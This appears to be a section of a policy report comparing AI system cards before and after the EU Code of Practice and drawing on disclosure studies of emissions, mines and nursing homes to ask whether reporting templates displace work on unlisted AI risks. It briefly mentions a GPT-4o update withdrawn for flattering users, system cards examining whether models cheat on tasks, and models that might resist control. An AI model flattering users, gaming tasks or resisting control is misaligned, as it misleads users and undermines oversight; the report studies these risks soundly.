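### System cards before and after the Code

System cards, like model cards, report the tests a developer ran on a new model. They reflect safety work more directly than policies do, because a company has to run a test before it can report the result. The table compares cards that OpenAI and Anthropic published in 2024 with cards from the second half of 2025, soon after the EU finished its Code. The two template columns refer to the White House commitments and the EU Code's safety chapter.

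| Subject of tests | GPT-4o (2024) | GPT-5 (2025) | Claude 3 (2024) | Claude 4.5 (2025) | Listed in 2024? | Listed in late 2025? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological threats | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cyberattacks | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Autonomy or self-improvement | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | As self-replication | As loss of control |
| Persuasion | Yes | No longer tracked | Not tracked | Not tracked | No | Yes |
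| Social bias | Across accents | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Example only |
| Sycophancy | No | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| Welfare of the model | No | No | No | Yes | No | No |

The three subjects that stayed on the lists also stayed in the cards, which is consistent with every account of why templates and company priorities match. The other subjects in the table match the lists poorly. OpenAI tested for persuasion when no template named it and had stopped by the time the EU named it. Both companies added tests for sycophancy, which neither template lists.

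OpenAI probably added its new sycophancy test because of a product failure. In April 2025 the company withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it flattered users excessively, and later admitted that its release process had no specific test for sycophancy. It included one when it released GPT-5 that August.

*AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) reviewed documents from five developers and describes how much the cards differ in other respects. Google's document for Gemini 3 has a section on sustainability. OpenAI's has the most extensive safety evaluations, including attacks on the model by several outside organisations, while Anthropic's goes into the most detail about how its models behave as agents and whether they cheat on tasks. Companies with the same obligations under the Code evidently had plenty of freedom to choose what to emphasise.

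However, OpenAI released GPT-5 less than a month after the final Code was published, and developers plan many of their tests well before release. System cards from late 2025 mostly cover what companies wanted to test anyway, and OpenAI and Anthropic have both released several newer models since. Those cards still included subjects the Code doesn't list, but the Code had had little time to displace them.

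### Emotional reliance and self-harm

None of the frontier lists includes emotional reliance on chatbots, but OpenAI raised the subject before anyone sued it over a user's death. In its August 2024 system card for GPT-4o, it described early testers who talked to the model as if they shared a bond with it, and said it would study emotional reliance further. In March 2025, it published research with the MIT Media Lab that included a four-week trial with nearly 1,000 people.

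Studying a problem is different from making every new model pass a test for it, and that step came only after a good deal of outside pressure:

- October 2024: the mother of a 14-year-old boy who had died by suicide sued Character.AI, a companion chatbot company.
- August 2025: the parents of a 16-year-old who had died by suicide sued OpenAI.
- September 2025: the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered seven companies to answer questions about companion chatbots, and OpenAI introduced parental controls.
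- October 2025: California passed a law on companion chatbots, SB 243. OpenAI said it would add emotional reliance and mental health emergencies to its standard tests for new models, which already covered suicide and self-harm.
- November 2025: Character.AI stopped letting under-18s hold open-ended conversations with its characters.
- June and October 2026: Florida sued OpenAI, and then eight other state attorneys general did. Tech Policy Press reported that the October complaints accuse the company of presenting ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not.

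The FTC ordered Alphabet, Character.AI, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how they test for and monitor harm before and after release, how they limit use by children and how they make money from keeping users engaged. The orders were effectively a reporting template and, unlike the Hiroshima questionnaire, were compulsory. So companies that seemed to be working on a risk the questionnaire didn't list were responding to a different official list, at least from September 2025.

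The dates suggest that the lawsuits mattered at least as much. OpenAI announced its parental controls before the FTC sent its orders, within days of the suit over the 16-year-old's death. The new standard tests came about six weeks after the orders and two months after the suit, too close to both to separate their effects. Character.AI's stated reasons for excluding teenagers included questions from regulators and news coverage. The attorneys general sued too late to have caused any of these changes, though their litigation gives OpenAI a reason to keep its own.

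Pressure on one company did not always reach its competitors. Strauss and colleagues point out that after families sued Character.AI, Meta loosened its rules to allow explicit romantic role-play with its own bots. In the multitask model, a lawsuit rewards work on an unlisted risk, but mainly for the company that is being sued or expects to be sued next.

California has since created a separate reporting requirement for companion chatbots. Under SB 243, from July 2027, operators must report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention on, among other things, how often they referred users to crisis services. This will produce the kind of regular figure that the frontier templates lack. It may also encourage companies to concentrate on referrals, which are easy to count, and do less about the months of growing dependence that can come before a crisis.

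This case is evidence against the strongest version of the displacement claim, because companies expanded work on an unlisted risk while also taking on new duties under the EU Code. But the frontier lists could still have done some harm. OpenAI identified emotional reliance as a risk in August 2024 and added it to its standard tests 14 months later. A template that named the risk might have shortened that delay, though nobody outside the company knows what its safety staff were doing in the meantime.

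### The welfare of AI models

Anthropic studies whether its models might have experiences or interests that matter morally, and legal pressure can't explain this work. No template lists the subject, no regulator has demanded answers about it, and a model can't sue. Anthropic announced a research programme on it in April 2025. That August it gave some Claude models the ability to end persistently abusive conversations, and in November it promised to preserve the weights of its publicly released models. *AI Transparency Atlas* mentions welfare assessments in its account of Claude 4.5 but not in those of other companies' models.

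The most likely explanation is that some of the company's leaders and staff care about the question. This corresponds to *v*, the value a company places on work nobody rewards. The work may also help with listed risks. Anthropic said that letting a model end conversations was also relevant to alignment and safeguards, and a researcher who studies what a model prefers may learn something about whether it would resist control.

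Anthropic's welfare work is much weaker evidence about large projects. It began with one specialist, and a welfare section adds little to the cost of testing a frontier model. A company might pay for that and still refuse to fund a five-year study of how chatbots affect teenagers.

Strauss and colleagues regard companies' interest in model values and consciousness as part of the problem, a sign that attention is shifting away from the harm deployed products do to people. They have no spending data to show that work on the first reduced work on the second. But work on one unlisted topic may displace work on another without any template causing it, and a comparison of listed and unlisted risks would miss this.

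## What sustainability reporting rules did to the things reported

Carbon emissions and mining injuries are much easier to count than an AI company's safety effort. Governments have required some companies to report these emissions and injuries but not other, similar companies, so researchers can compare the two groups. Several good studies found that companies did better on the things they had to report, at least for a while. The results are less consistent for an EU law that gave companies broad topics to write about but required no particular figures. Most AI templates are closer to that law than to the emissions and injury rules.

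### From questionnaires to mandatory standards

Early climate reporting resembled AI safety reporting. *Unmitigated?* recounts that companies described their emissions and climate risks in inconsistent formats and wording, and that outside organisations tried to collect and compare what they wrote. One of these, the Carbon Disclosure Project, collects voluntary reports and scores companies on how credible and complete their answers are, but sets no binding standard. In 2017 the Task Force on Climate-related Financial Disclosures recommended a common set of topics, which mandatory international standards now include.

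The United States made factories report greenhouse gases from 2010, and Britain made listed companies do so from 2013. In 2014 the EU passed a directive requiring large companies to report on social and environmental matters. It has since added a second directive with detailed standards, and a Taxonomy, a legal list of economic activities that count as environmentally sustainable.

The best natural experiments come from the earlier laws, so they provide much more evidence about mandatory reporting than about the shared vocabulary that came later.

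### Carbon emissions in British annual reports

A 2013 British rule required listed companies incorporated in the UK to disclose their greenhouse gas emissions in their annual reports, but not to reduce them. *The impact of carbon disclosure mandates on emissions and financial operating performance* (Downar, Ernstberger and colleagues, 2021) tested whether the companies cut their emissions anyway, using data from 2009 to 2018 on 24 UK companies and just over 100 listed companies from other EU countries.

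The researchers used a method called difference-in-differences, which means they subtracted the change in emissions at companies the law didn't cover from the change at companies it did. If they had only compared British emissions before and after the law, they would have attributed every fall to it, including falls caused by fuel prices or a weak economy.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that average emissions fall from 100 to 81 at the UK companies and from 100 to 88 at the others. If the UK companies had followed the others, they would have ended at 88. They ended at 81, which is 8 percent lower, and that 8 percent is the estimated effect of the law. Researchers usually do the sum in logarithms, which turn ratios into differences:

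effect = (ln UK after − ln UK before) − (ln others after − ln others before)

The first bracket is −0.211 and the second is −0.128, so the effect is −0.083. Since e^−0.083 is 0.92, this is again a fall of 8 percent.

In the real data, Downar and colleagues also found that emissions fell by about 8 percent. Emissions relative to sales fell by about 10 percent, so the companies hadn't simply produced less.

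The method assumes that British emissions would have moved in step with the others without the law, which nobody can check directly. The two groups did move together in the three years before the rule, though Downar and colleagues could not rule out an earlier divergence. They excluded power stations, because Britain introduced an extra carbon charge for electricity producers in the same year as the rule, and plants that had closed, because a plant can close for many reasons.

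The 8 percent estimate depends on these choices. Starting the comparison only three years before the rule gives a fall of roughly 5 to 10 percent, while treating every closure as a response to the rule gives more than 20 percent. Downar and colleagues put the fall at 14 to 18 percent in an earlier version of the paper. Jouvenot and Krueger (2019), in *Mandatory Corporate Carbon Disclosure*, studied the same law and found a fall of about 16 percent, using figures that companies had disclosed voluntarily and estimates by private data firms. All the estimates show a fall, but its size is less certain than the 8 percent figure suggests. The 2013 rules also introduced reporting on diversity, human rights and wider environmental matters, so carbon reporting may not explain the whole fall.

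Much of the information was already public. European plants had to report verified emissions to an open register, and more than two-thirds of the UK companies in the study took part in the Carbon Disclosure Project. But before 2013, anyone who wanted a company's total had to work out which plants it owned and add up their emissions. The rule put that total in a document that investors read. Downar and colleagues call this a "pillory" effect.

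British companies' emissions dropped as soon as the rule applied, but the gap between them and the other European companies closed after about two years. The other companies may have been catching up, since the EU passed its own directive in 2014. The British companies may also have made the easy cuts first and then stopped. Researchers who study AI companies in the first two years of the EU Code could likewise mistake a temporary change for a lasting one.

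Such a study would be difficult anyway, because there is only one large developer to compare with the signatories, and no public register covers safety work from before the Code.

### Sending figures to the regulator and publishing them

A delay between reporting and publication in the United States makes it possible to separate their effects. In 2010 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) began requiring over 6,200 industrial facilities, which together produced about half of the country's greenhouse gases, to measure and report their emissions. It didn't publish the first figures until January 2012.

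*Greenhouse Gas Disclosure and Emissions Benchmarking* (Tomar, 2023) compared American facilities with Canadian ones, many of which had been disclosing their emissions for years. Emissions at the American facilities did not change significantly when they started reporting to the EPA in private, though Tomar had to estimate their emissions for 2008 and 2009, before they were required to measure them. After the EPA published the data, emissions at the American facilities fell by 7.9 percent relative to the Canadian ones between 2010 and 2013.

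Tomar found little sign that facilities had lowered their reported emissions by making less or by moving production abroad. The cuts were concentrated in industries that are hard to move, such as cement. Emissions per unit of output fell by about 7 percent, although that estimate is less certain.

Tomar's explanation is that facilities learned from their competitors' figures. The EPA data often went down to individual boilers and furnaces, so an engineer could see where a plant was doing worse than similar plants. Several results support this:

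- Facilities that looked dirtier than their peers in the published data made larger cuts afterwards. The pattern disappeared when Tomar used fresher figures that nobody outside the EPA could yet have seen.
- Differences in emissions within industries shrank by 20 to 31 percent.
- Companies that often looked up their rivals' financial filings made larger cuts than companies that didn't.

Some improvements were quick. A new control system and sensors, installed in three days at an arsenal in New York State, cut one boiler's carbon dioxide emissions by 4 percent.

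Facilities also cut emissions more in states whose senators favoured action on climate change, which suggests that their owners were worried about future laws. Tomar found no strong evidence of pressure from investors, customers or the general public. Investors had shown little interest when the EPA proposed the programme. Of the 766 letters the agency received about the largest source of emissions, none came from investors, seven came from environmental advocates, and the vast majority came from manufacturers who thought the requirements excessive.

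### Mine safety records in financial reports

Investors were far more important in mining. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, mostly a US financial reform, required public companies that own mines to include injuries and safety citations in their financial reports. The mine safety regulator already published the same records on its website.

*The real effects of mandated information on social responsibility in financial reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2017) compared mines whose owners had to file such reports with mines whose owners didn't. After the change, the first group had about 11 percent fewer citations and 13 percent fewer injuries, according to *Is Dodd-Frank an Instrument of Social Change?*, a summary by Chicago Booth, part of the university where most of the researchers worked. Companies can sometimes report fewer injuries without having fewer, but government inspectors write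 the citations, so the fall was probably real. Productivity also fell by 0.9 percent.

A company that received an imminent-danger order also had to report it in a separate filing to the financial regulator. Mutual funds reduced their holdings more than twice as much after these filings as when an order appeared only on the mine regulator's website. The typical share price reaction to a citation was also 1.4 percentage points worse. The same facts were already public, but apparently many investors hadn't looked them up.

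The British carbon rule may have cut emissions through pressure from several groups at once. *Mandatory Corporate Carbon Disclosure* attributes the fall to a mix of large investors, other stakeholders and competitors. It also found that companies that disclosed low emissions for their industry had higher share prices than the researchers would otherwise have expected, and those that disclosed high emissions had lower ones. A government can't easily predict which readers of a disclosure will make a company change.

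### Broad topics and no set figures

Starting with the 2017 financial year, the EU's 2014 directive required listed companies, banks and insurers with more than 500 employees to report on the environment, employees and social matters, human rights, and corruption. The directive set no compulsory indicators and let companies choose their own reporting framework. They could omit a topic if they explained why. Auditors had to check that a company had provided the information, but most countries didn't require anyone to verify it. Each country set its own penalties, and Italy's ranged from €20,000 to €150,000.

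Researchers disagree about whether this worked. Fiechter, Hitz and Lehmann (2022), in *Real Effects of a Widespread CSR Reporting Mandate*, found that companies increased their social and environmental activities, starting before the directive took effect. The increase was concentrated in companies that had previously done and reported little. They also found new initiatives and better internal systems for managing these issues, and concluded that the change went beyond greenwashing.

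de Villiers, Dumay and colleagues (2025), in *Does mandating corporate social and environmental disclosure improve social and environmental performance?*, found no improvement. They followed about 350 European companies and 470 American ones from 2009 to 2020, using scores from a commercial ratings database. Environmental scores rose steadily on both sides of the Atlantic, and the gap between them hardly changed.

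De Villiers and colleagues think British companies explain the earlier result from Fiechter and colleagues. Nearly a third of the European companies in that earlier study were British, and these had to comply with other new laws, including the Modern Slavery Act of 2015. The study also covered only one year after the directive took effect. When de Villiers and colleagues added British companies to their own sample, they found a weak improvement in social performance but none in environmental performance.

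Ernst's *Corporate environmental performance under the NFRD* used estimates of physical quantities instead of ratings and found a large effect. European companies cut greenhouse gas emissions by 14 to 22 percent compared with companies outside the scope of the Non-Financial Reporting Directive (NFRD), depending on the statistical method. The 14 percent figure seems to cover only direct emissions, and the corresponding figure for total emissions works out at about 17 percent.

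The choice of measure may account for some of the disagreement. The ratings combine hundreds of data points, so a real cut in emissions could barely change a rating. Ernst's figures are closer to what matters, but their supplier uses its own estimates when companies publish nothing.

The choice of comparison group may matter even more. Ernst found that American companies with a subsidiary in the EU also cut their emissions, by about 19 percent relative to companies that operated only in the United States. If the directive caused this, it probably also affected some of the American companies that de Villiers and colleagues treated as unaffected, which would hide an improvement in Europe. Ernst kept such companies out of the main comparison. But it's a little suspicious that the effect was almost as large in companies with perhaps one European subsidiary as in companies based in the EU. Large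 international companies may have been cutting emissions for other reasons, which Ernst's adjustments for size and industry might not fully account for.

The same problem would affect any study of the EU Code. The large American developers sell their models in Europe, so it would be hard to find a comparable developer that is not subject to European rules.

Ernst's results by industry make the directive look less effective than the overall figure does. Total emissions fell significantly among financial and health care companies, but not among energy, materials or utility companies. The average energy company in the data emitted 13.6 million tonnes a year, and the average financial company emitted less than 0.4 million. Ernst suggests this is because heavy emitters would need expensive new technology to cut emissions, while banks and health care companies are more sensitive to what investors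 and customers think.

On balance, the evidence that reporting rules change behaviour is weaker when the rules list broad topics than when they require a number. De Villiers and colleagues go further and suggest that disclosure mandates are unlikely to improve practice anywhere. That is hard to reconcile with the carbon and mining studies, where the required information was much more specific.

The directive also required companies to give reasons for leaving out risks. Its overall results are too mixed to recommend that rule strongly, and nobody has separated the rule's effect from that of the rest of the directive.

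### What companies choose to report

Companies that report voluntarily tend to stress their good effects and play down or omit the harmful ones, which is called selective disclosure. The directive still left room for this, although a mandate should make it harder. It didn't specify which emissions figure to report, so a company could choose an unrevealing one and write at length about its recycling. A company could also withhold information about pending business if disclosing it would seriously harm its commercial position. De Villiers and colleagues see a dilemma in vague rules, which discourage companies from just ticking boxes but also leave everyone unsure what a company should report.

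The EU's later directive tries to deal with this by combining detailed standards with a principle called double materiality. For each topic, a company has to consider both how the topic could affect its finances and how the company affects people and the environment. If either effect matters, the company has to report on the topic.

Double materiality, which requires companies to report their effects on others as well as their own financial risks, would make a large difference to AI reporting. A company that expects to gain power from AI has no financial reason to list the concentration of power as a risk. Under double materiality, it would have to consider how its gain might affect everybody else.

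However, the company still does the assessment itself, and it can decide that an awkward topic doesn't matter enough to report. Signatories to the EU Code have similar freedom with risks beyond the four specified ones. A thorough assessment is also a lot of work, and Ernst notes that the EU has been debating how to simplify its reporting rules to reduce the burden on companies. Simpler rules could shorten reports by removing useless detail or topics that companies would rather not discuss.

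Under the Taxonomy, companies report how much of their turnover and investment falls within a list of sustainable activities. A rising share could mean that a company has built a wind farm, or that it has realised a factory it already owned meets the definition. To tell these apart, a researcher would need to know what the company newly built or bought and what it would have built without the list. AI companies can relabel existing safety work in the same way.

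### Whether AI safety reporting meets the same conditions

Downar and colleagues use earlier research to list the conditions under which reporting is likely to change the activities that companies report on. The standard has to be precise and enforceable. It must give the public new information or make existing information easier to use. The information has to matter to the value of the business, and managers need the freedom and a reason to improve. The British carbon rule arguably met all of these conditions, while AI safety templates meet some of them.

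AI safety reporting templates compare worst with sustainability rules on measurement. A tonne of carbon dioxide is the same quantity at every company and in every year, and independent verifiers check the European emissions figures. AI companies design most of their own safety tests and change them as models improve, so a company's 2025 score may not be comparable with its 2026 score or with a competitor's.

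Incidents are easier to count, but a company that monitors its models closely will find more of them than one that barely looks. Rewarding low incident counts would therefore reward poor monitoring. Mine safety has a similar problem, but inspectors visit mines whether or not the owner has reported anything.

AI templates could help companies compare themselves with their peers more than present results suggest. Competitors already borrow wording from each other's safety documents, but they mostly lack the technical detail that the American factories had about how a rival does the same job. Many companies that answered the Hiroshima questionnaire opposed rankings. The facilities in Tomar's study could make comparisons without an official ranking because they had detailed figures in a common format.

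The fullest AI safety reports go only to regulators, which matters because Tomar's study suggests that private reporting alone may do little. The comparison is slightly unfair to the AI Office, which can challenge what a company tells it, whereas the EPA was mainly collecting data for possible future rules. There are also good reasons to keep some AI safety details secret, such as which prompts produce dangerous biological advice, a problem that reporting on boilers doesn't raise.

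The penalties in the laws on AI look stronger than those in the EU's reporting directive, since a fine of 3 percent of worldwide turnover would hurt a large company far more than one of €150,000. But penalties don't explain the American carbon results very well. The EPA could fine companies up to $37,500 a day for reporting violations, but when Tomar wrote, it had never taken enforcement action under the programme. The threat of future climate laws seems to have motivated companies more. AI companies face a similar threat while legislators decide how strictly to regulate them, so some of what they do after a template appears may be an attempt to influence the next law.

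If a regulator can't tell good safety work from bad, heavy fines could do harm by pushing companies to produce more documents instead of better work.

Managers also need a way to improve the figure they report. Many factories had cheap options, such as better boiler controls, but the heaviest emitters in Ernst's data would have needed costly new technology and did not significantly reduce their total emissions. AI companies could respond to a template in the same way. They already know how to run more red teaming or pay more for reported flaws. But nobody yet has a reliable way to keep control of a model much more capable than its developers, and adding a "loss of control" heading to the template doesn't give companies one.

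## What happened to matters left off the form

To detect displacement directly, a researcher needs records of things that companies did not have to report, kept by somebody else both before and after the form appeared. Such records existed for American nursing homes and power plants. Studies that used them found displacement in some cases, no change in others, and spillover in still others.

### What inspectors found in nursing homes

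In April 2002 the US Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services, which oversees nursing homes, began publishing comparable quality scores for homes in six states, and it extended the scheme nationwide that November. The scores covered matters such as how many residents needed help with daily activities. State inspectors already looked at much more. They check about 190 items, grouped under quality of care, quality of life and administration, and issue a citation for each one that falls below the minimum standard.

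In *Multitasking, Information Disclosure, and Product Quality*, Lu (2012) found that nursing homes improved on the measures in the published scores and got worse on others. Lu found no evidence that they had cut the resources they put into quality, so they seem to have moved effort from unreported matters to reported ones, as the multitask model describes.

Lu's *How Do Nonprofits Respond to Quality Disclosure?* gives more detailed numbers on the same policy. The sample was 5,434 homes inspected between January and September 2002, some before the scores appeared and some after. Lu compared the change in the six pilot states with the change in states that didn't have the scheme yet.

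| Outcome | In the published scores? | Change in the pilot states |
|---|---|---|
| Residents with bladder or bowel problems | Yes | Down about one percentage point, against an average of 4.6 percent |
| Residents confined to bed | Yes | Down |
| Three other measures, including depression | Yes | No significant change |
| Other items under quality of care | No | Almost none |
| Quality of life and administration | No | More citations |
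| All citations | Some | Up by 1.2 per inspection |

Lu's explanation is that unreported care items are related to the reported ones in two opposite ways. They compete for nurses' time, but they also share some of the work. A nurse who gets a resident out of bed more often may notice an untreated wound. The two effects seem to have cancelled out, leaving k, the degree to which two tasks compete, at about zero for this pair. Quality of life and administration shared less work with the reported measures but still needed staff time, so k was above zero there.

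Nonprofit homes responded the same way as for-profit homes, although they had fewer citations to begin with. The multitask model predicts this if nonprofits place a higher value, v, on all their work. By the same reasoning, an AI company that cares more about safety than its competitors could still neglect unlisted risks once it has to report on listed ones.

The size of the reward may have mattered too. Among nonprofit homes, each additional percentage point of revenue from donations was associated with 0.39 more citations per inspection after the scores appeared. Lu suspects that homes dependent on donors had more to gain from good published scores. Only about half of the nonprofits reported donation figures, so this result is less certain than the others.

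None of this shows that residents were worse off overall. Lu points out that the published measures may be the ones that matter most to residents' health, in which case moving effort towards them could be a good use of limited staff. The study also covers less than six months after the scores first appeared.

### Why another nursing home study found spillover

Werner, Konetzka and Kruse (2009), in *Impact of Public Reporting on Unreported Quality of Care*, reached a more hopeful conclusion about the same policy. They studied patients who went to 13,683 facilities to recover after a hospital stay between 1999 and 2005. Reported and unreported clinical care both improved overall once the scores were public. Unreported care improved most at facilities that scored well or had made large gains on the reported measures, but it stayed the same or got worse at low-scoring facilities.

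The two studies' results conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Werner and colleagues measured only clinical care, and Lu also found almost no deterioration in unreported clinical care. The damage in Lu's data was in quality of life and administration, which the other study didn't measure. Clinical results alone would therefore hide the harm from publishing scores, and the total number of citations would make that harm seem to extend to everything left out.

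Time may explain some of the remaining difference. Werner and colleagues followed homes for about three years after the scores appeared, long enough for k to fall as homes hired and retrained staff.

The third difference is that Lu had states without the scheme to compare with, while Werner and colleagues mainly related changes in unreported care to changes in reported care at the same facility. A facility with a capable new manager would improve on both even if the two kinds of work competed. So their results are consistent with a k below zero, but good management could also explain them.

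*Impact of Public Reporting on Quality of Postacute Care*, another study by Werner and colleagues, deals with this problem by using small nursing homes, which were exempt from public reporting, as a comparison group. Two of the three reported measures improved. Avoidable returns to hospital, which the scores didn't include, did not fall significantly and in some cases became more common. These returns depend on many kinds of care, so they are a good test of whether improvement spread beyond the reported measures. The results suggest a k of around zero, with little spillover and no clear displacement.

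The government later gave some of the omitted matters more weight. According to *Written Testimony of Susan Feng Lu* (2023), the five-star ratings that the government introduced in 2008 rely heavily on inspectors' citations. A nursing home can therefore now lose stars for neglecting residents' quality of life. This was possible because inspectors had been checking those matters all along.

### Power plants below the reporting threshold

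The American greenhouse gas programme, which led factories to cut their emissions after the data became public, applies to facilities that emit more than 25,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. Power plants of every size were already reporting emissions to the government, in a form that few outsiders used. In *The Real Effects of Mandatory CSR Disclosure on Emissions*, Yang, Muller and Liang (2021) could therefore track plants on both sides of the threshold. Their main sample had 2,055 plants that burned coal, oil or gas between 2004 and 2018.

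Plants in the programme cut their emissions per unit of electricity by 7 percent relative to exempt plants. But some companies owned plants of both kinds, and emission rates at their exempt plants rose by 25 to 56 percent compared with plants whose owners had nothing to report. Average rates across all of a company's plants did not change significantly, and Yang, Muller and Liang conclude in the published version of the study that the reduction "no longer holds at the firm level".

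This appears to be strong evidence that k was above zero and that the displacement was large. The percentages are slightly too low because they are differences in logarithms, and converting them gives 28 to 74 percent. There are still two reasons to be cautious.

The comparison group is small. About 93 percent of the company-level observations come from companies with at least one reporting plant, so only roughly 50 observations, spread over nine years, represent companies without one. The lower of the two estimates is also statistically significant only by a loose standard.

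The other is the quantity of carbon dioxide. A plant that stays exempt emits less than 25,000 tonnes a year, so even a 74 percent increase adds at most about 11,000 tonnes. A 7 percent cut at a plant of average output in the sample saves nearly 80,000 tonnes. The average company owned about four reporting plants and between one and two exempt ones, so the increases could have undone only a small part of the cuts. Imprecise estimates may better explain why the study found no significant change at company level. The study is stronger evidence that companies respond to a reporting threshold than that their response made the rule useless.

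It is also unclear how the rates rose. NBER's *Emissions Disclosure Requirements Lower CO₂ Output* (2021), a summary of the study, says companies appeared to have shifted production to their smaller facilities. But producing more electricity doesn't by itself raise a plant's emissions per unit. The plants would also have had to run less efficiently or burn dirtier fuel.

The computing threshold in California's SB 53 creates a similar cutoff. A developer could test its largest model carefully and give less attention to a smaller one with some of the same dangerous abilities. Yang and colleagues recommend reporting rules without thresholds. For AI, this would require documents from every small developer that only a few companies have the staff to write, so a threshold based on what a model can do might be a better compromise.

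Companies could also move emissions to their suppliers rather than to their own exempt plants. Tan, Luo and Su tested for this across several countries in *Mandatory GHG disclosure and corporate emissions* and found that mandatory disclosure lowered emissions in companies' supply chains as well as their own. That would fit a k at or below zero, perhaps because a company that learns to measure its own emissions finds it easier to question its suppliers. But supply-chain emissions are much harder to measure than a company's direct emissions, and many of the figures are estimates.

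### When a falling total is partly an illusion

The Toxics Release Inventory, a public register of chemical releases by American industry, also has thresholds. They are based on how much of a chemical a facility handles, not how much it releases. A facility generally has to report a listed chemical only if it manufactures or processes more than 25,000 pounds of it in a year, or uses more than 10,000 pounds in some other way.

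Suppose a factory processes 26,000 pounds of a solvent and releases 1,000 pounds into the air. The next year it processes 24,000 pounds and releases 950. Its releases fell by 5 percent, but in the register they fell from 1,000 pounds to nothing.

Bennear (2008), in *What do we really know?*, used Massachusetts data to estimate the size of this effect. According to an EPA summary of an earlier version, up to 40 percent of the apparent decline in the state's toxic releases may have come from facilities dropping below the reporting thresholds. Some may have done so on purpose, while others may have needed less of the chemical. The result shows that the register can exaggerate progress even on the chemicals it lists. It doesn't support any particular value of k, because releases could disappear from the register without anyone moving effort from one chemical to another.

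Something similar can happen when an AI company sets criteria for which risks to track. After OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion in 2025, a count of the dangerous capabilities in its assessments would have dropped by one, even if its models were just as persuasive as before.

A factory can also leave the register by replacing a listed chemical with one that isn't on the list. The register can't show this because it has no entry for the substitute. *Information Disclosure Policy*, by Bae, Wilcoxen and Popp, offers indirect evidence on a related problem by comparing two ways American states used the register's data. Some states mainly passed on the raw figures for local plants, which reduced the pounds released but had little effect on health risks. States that turned the data into more refined reports and analysis significantly reduced health risks.

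One possible reason is that factories under pressure to reduce total pounds cut heavy but fairly harmless chemicals first. Switching from one listed chemical to a lighter but more poisonous one would look much the same. Viewed as two tasks, cutting pounds and cutting danger seem to have been nearly independent here, with k close to zero, until readers could see the danger as well as the pounds. Counting an AI company's safety tests has the same weakness, because a company could double the number by adding easy tests for mild harms.

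### Poverty donations and pollution in China

The nursing home and power plant studies compare reported and unreported versions of broadly similar work. *The Externalities of ESG Disclosure* (Jiang, Kang and Liang, 2024), a study of environmental, social and governance (ESG) reporting, examines two subjects with almost nothing in common. In 2016 China's securities regulator began requiring all listed companies to disclose their contributions to a national campaign against poverty. Companies that already had to publish social responsibility reports had to include the information there too, where it was more conspicuous.

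The researchers compared these companies with other listed companies from 2013 to 2019, using a sample of 2,376. On average, the companies with the more conspicuous duty increased their donations by about $500,000 more than the others and released 5,258 more tons of toxic pollutants. Their overall capital spending didn't change, so Jiang and colleagues conclude that they paid for the donations by spending less on the environment.

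This supports a k above zero. The two activities probably competed for money, since giving to poor villages doesn't use the same skills as cleaning factory smoke. The extra pollution was concentrated in companies that were short of funds and in competitive markets, which fits the fixed-budget version of the multitask model. However, preventing the extra pollution would have cost roughly $0.7 million to $2 million, more than the extra donations. Companies therefore appear to have saved more on pollution control than they gave away, so the donations can't be the whole explanation.

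Politics may explain the rest. Over the same period, state newspapers and city governments wrote more about poverty and less about the environment, and companies may have concluded that officials would forgive pollution more easily. Companies with more conspicuous reports also received more subsidies and cheaper loans. The disclosure rule was part of a campaign led by the president, so a form without such a campaign would probably have a weaker effect.

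A climate rule in the United States seems to have had the opposite effect. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues found in *How does mandatory climate change disclosure affect corporate social responsibility?* that official guidance on climate disclosure improved companies' overall social responsibility performance. If performance improved on subjects other than the climate, k would be below zero. But social responsibility scores usually include environmental performance, so some of the improvement could come from the climate work itself.

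### How far AI companies resemble nursing homes

Of these cases, the nursing homes are most like AI safety. In both, one organisation divides its staff between work that the public or a regulator will see and work that they mostly won't, and some of the unseen work resembles the reported work much more than the rest does. If AI companies respond as the homes did, work on unlisted risks that need the same methods as listed ones should hold steady or benefit. They would neglect unlisted risks that need different methods but draw on the same people or money.

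The effect would probably be smaller at the largest AI companies. Public insurance sets the price for most nursing home residents, so a home can't easily charge more to pay for extra nurses. A leading AI developer has far more freedom to hire, although its teams still compete for computing power. Small developers have less money to spare, so they are closer to the Chinese companies that polluted more.

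The nursing homes also had a stronger reason to care about their scores. When the scores first appeared, visits to the government's web pages on nursing home quality increased tenfold, and Lu found that demand became sensitive to the published measures. AI companies probably face much less of this pressure from customers. Legal penalties may eventually make up for this, but for now the reward for reporting on listed risks (b in the multitask model) is probably lower for AI companies. That should limit any displacement.

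### Which pairs of AI risks compete

No one has measured k for AI risks, so any estimate has to start from what the work involves. Tests for help with biological weapons and tests for hacking ability follow similar steps. Testers try to draw out the most a model can do, compare the result with what people can achieve, and then check whether the safeguards stop someone with bad intentions. A company can use much of the same software for both, and the same staff can monitor accounts for both kinds of misuse.

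The EU Code lists both biological weapons and cyberattacks, so companies are unlikely to neglect either risk under it. SB 53 lists biological weapons but leaves out cyberattacks that a person directs. Because the methods overlap so much, k is probably below zero for this pair, and the work that SB 53 encourages on biology should help companies deal with the attacks it omits. But a virologist can't judge whether a model has found a serious flaw in a banking system, and a company with money for only one new expert has to choose between the two subjects.

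Other pairs can be judged in the same way, though with less confidence:

| Listed risk | Risk outside the main lists | What the work has in common | Likely k |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful manipulation | Emotional reliance on chatbots | Trials with human participants, analysis of long conversations | Below 0, except just before a launch |
| Loss of control | Sycophancy | Tests of whether a model misleads people to win approval | Below 0 |
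| Cyber offence | Social bias | Little beyond the software that runs the tests | Slightly above 0 |

The result in the first row depends on which template a company follows. Under the EU Code, a company that builds a team to run manipulation trials could also have that team study emotional reliance. SB 53 lists neither risk, so it gives a company no reason to build the team.

CBRN testing and research on the concentration of power require very different expertise. A chemist can test whether a model gives useful instructions for making a nerve agent. Someone who studies concentration of power has to ask who controls the most capable models, what the developer's contracts and ownership allow, and whether a small group could use AI to escape the control of courts and voters. These are questions for lawyers, economists and political scientists, and no test before release will answer them.

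Even so, k could be low. Two projects that share no skills don't make each other easier, but they also don't compete for the same specialists. CBRN testing and research on power compete only for general resources such as money and managers' attention, so in a company with a growing budget, k might be only 0.1. In the worked example, a reward of 5 for listed work would then lower unlisted work from 9.1 to 8.6, which hardly matters.

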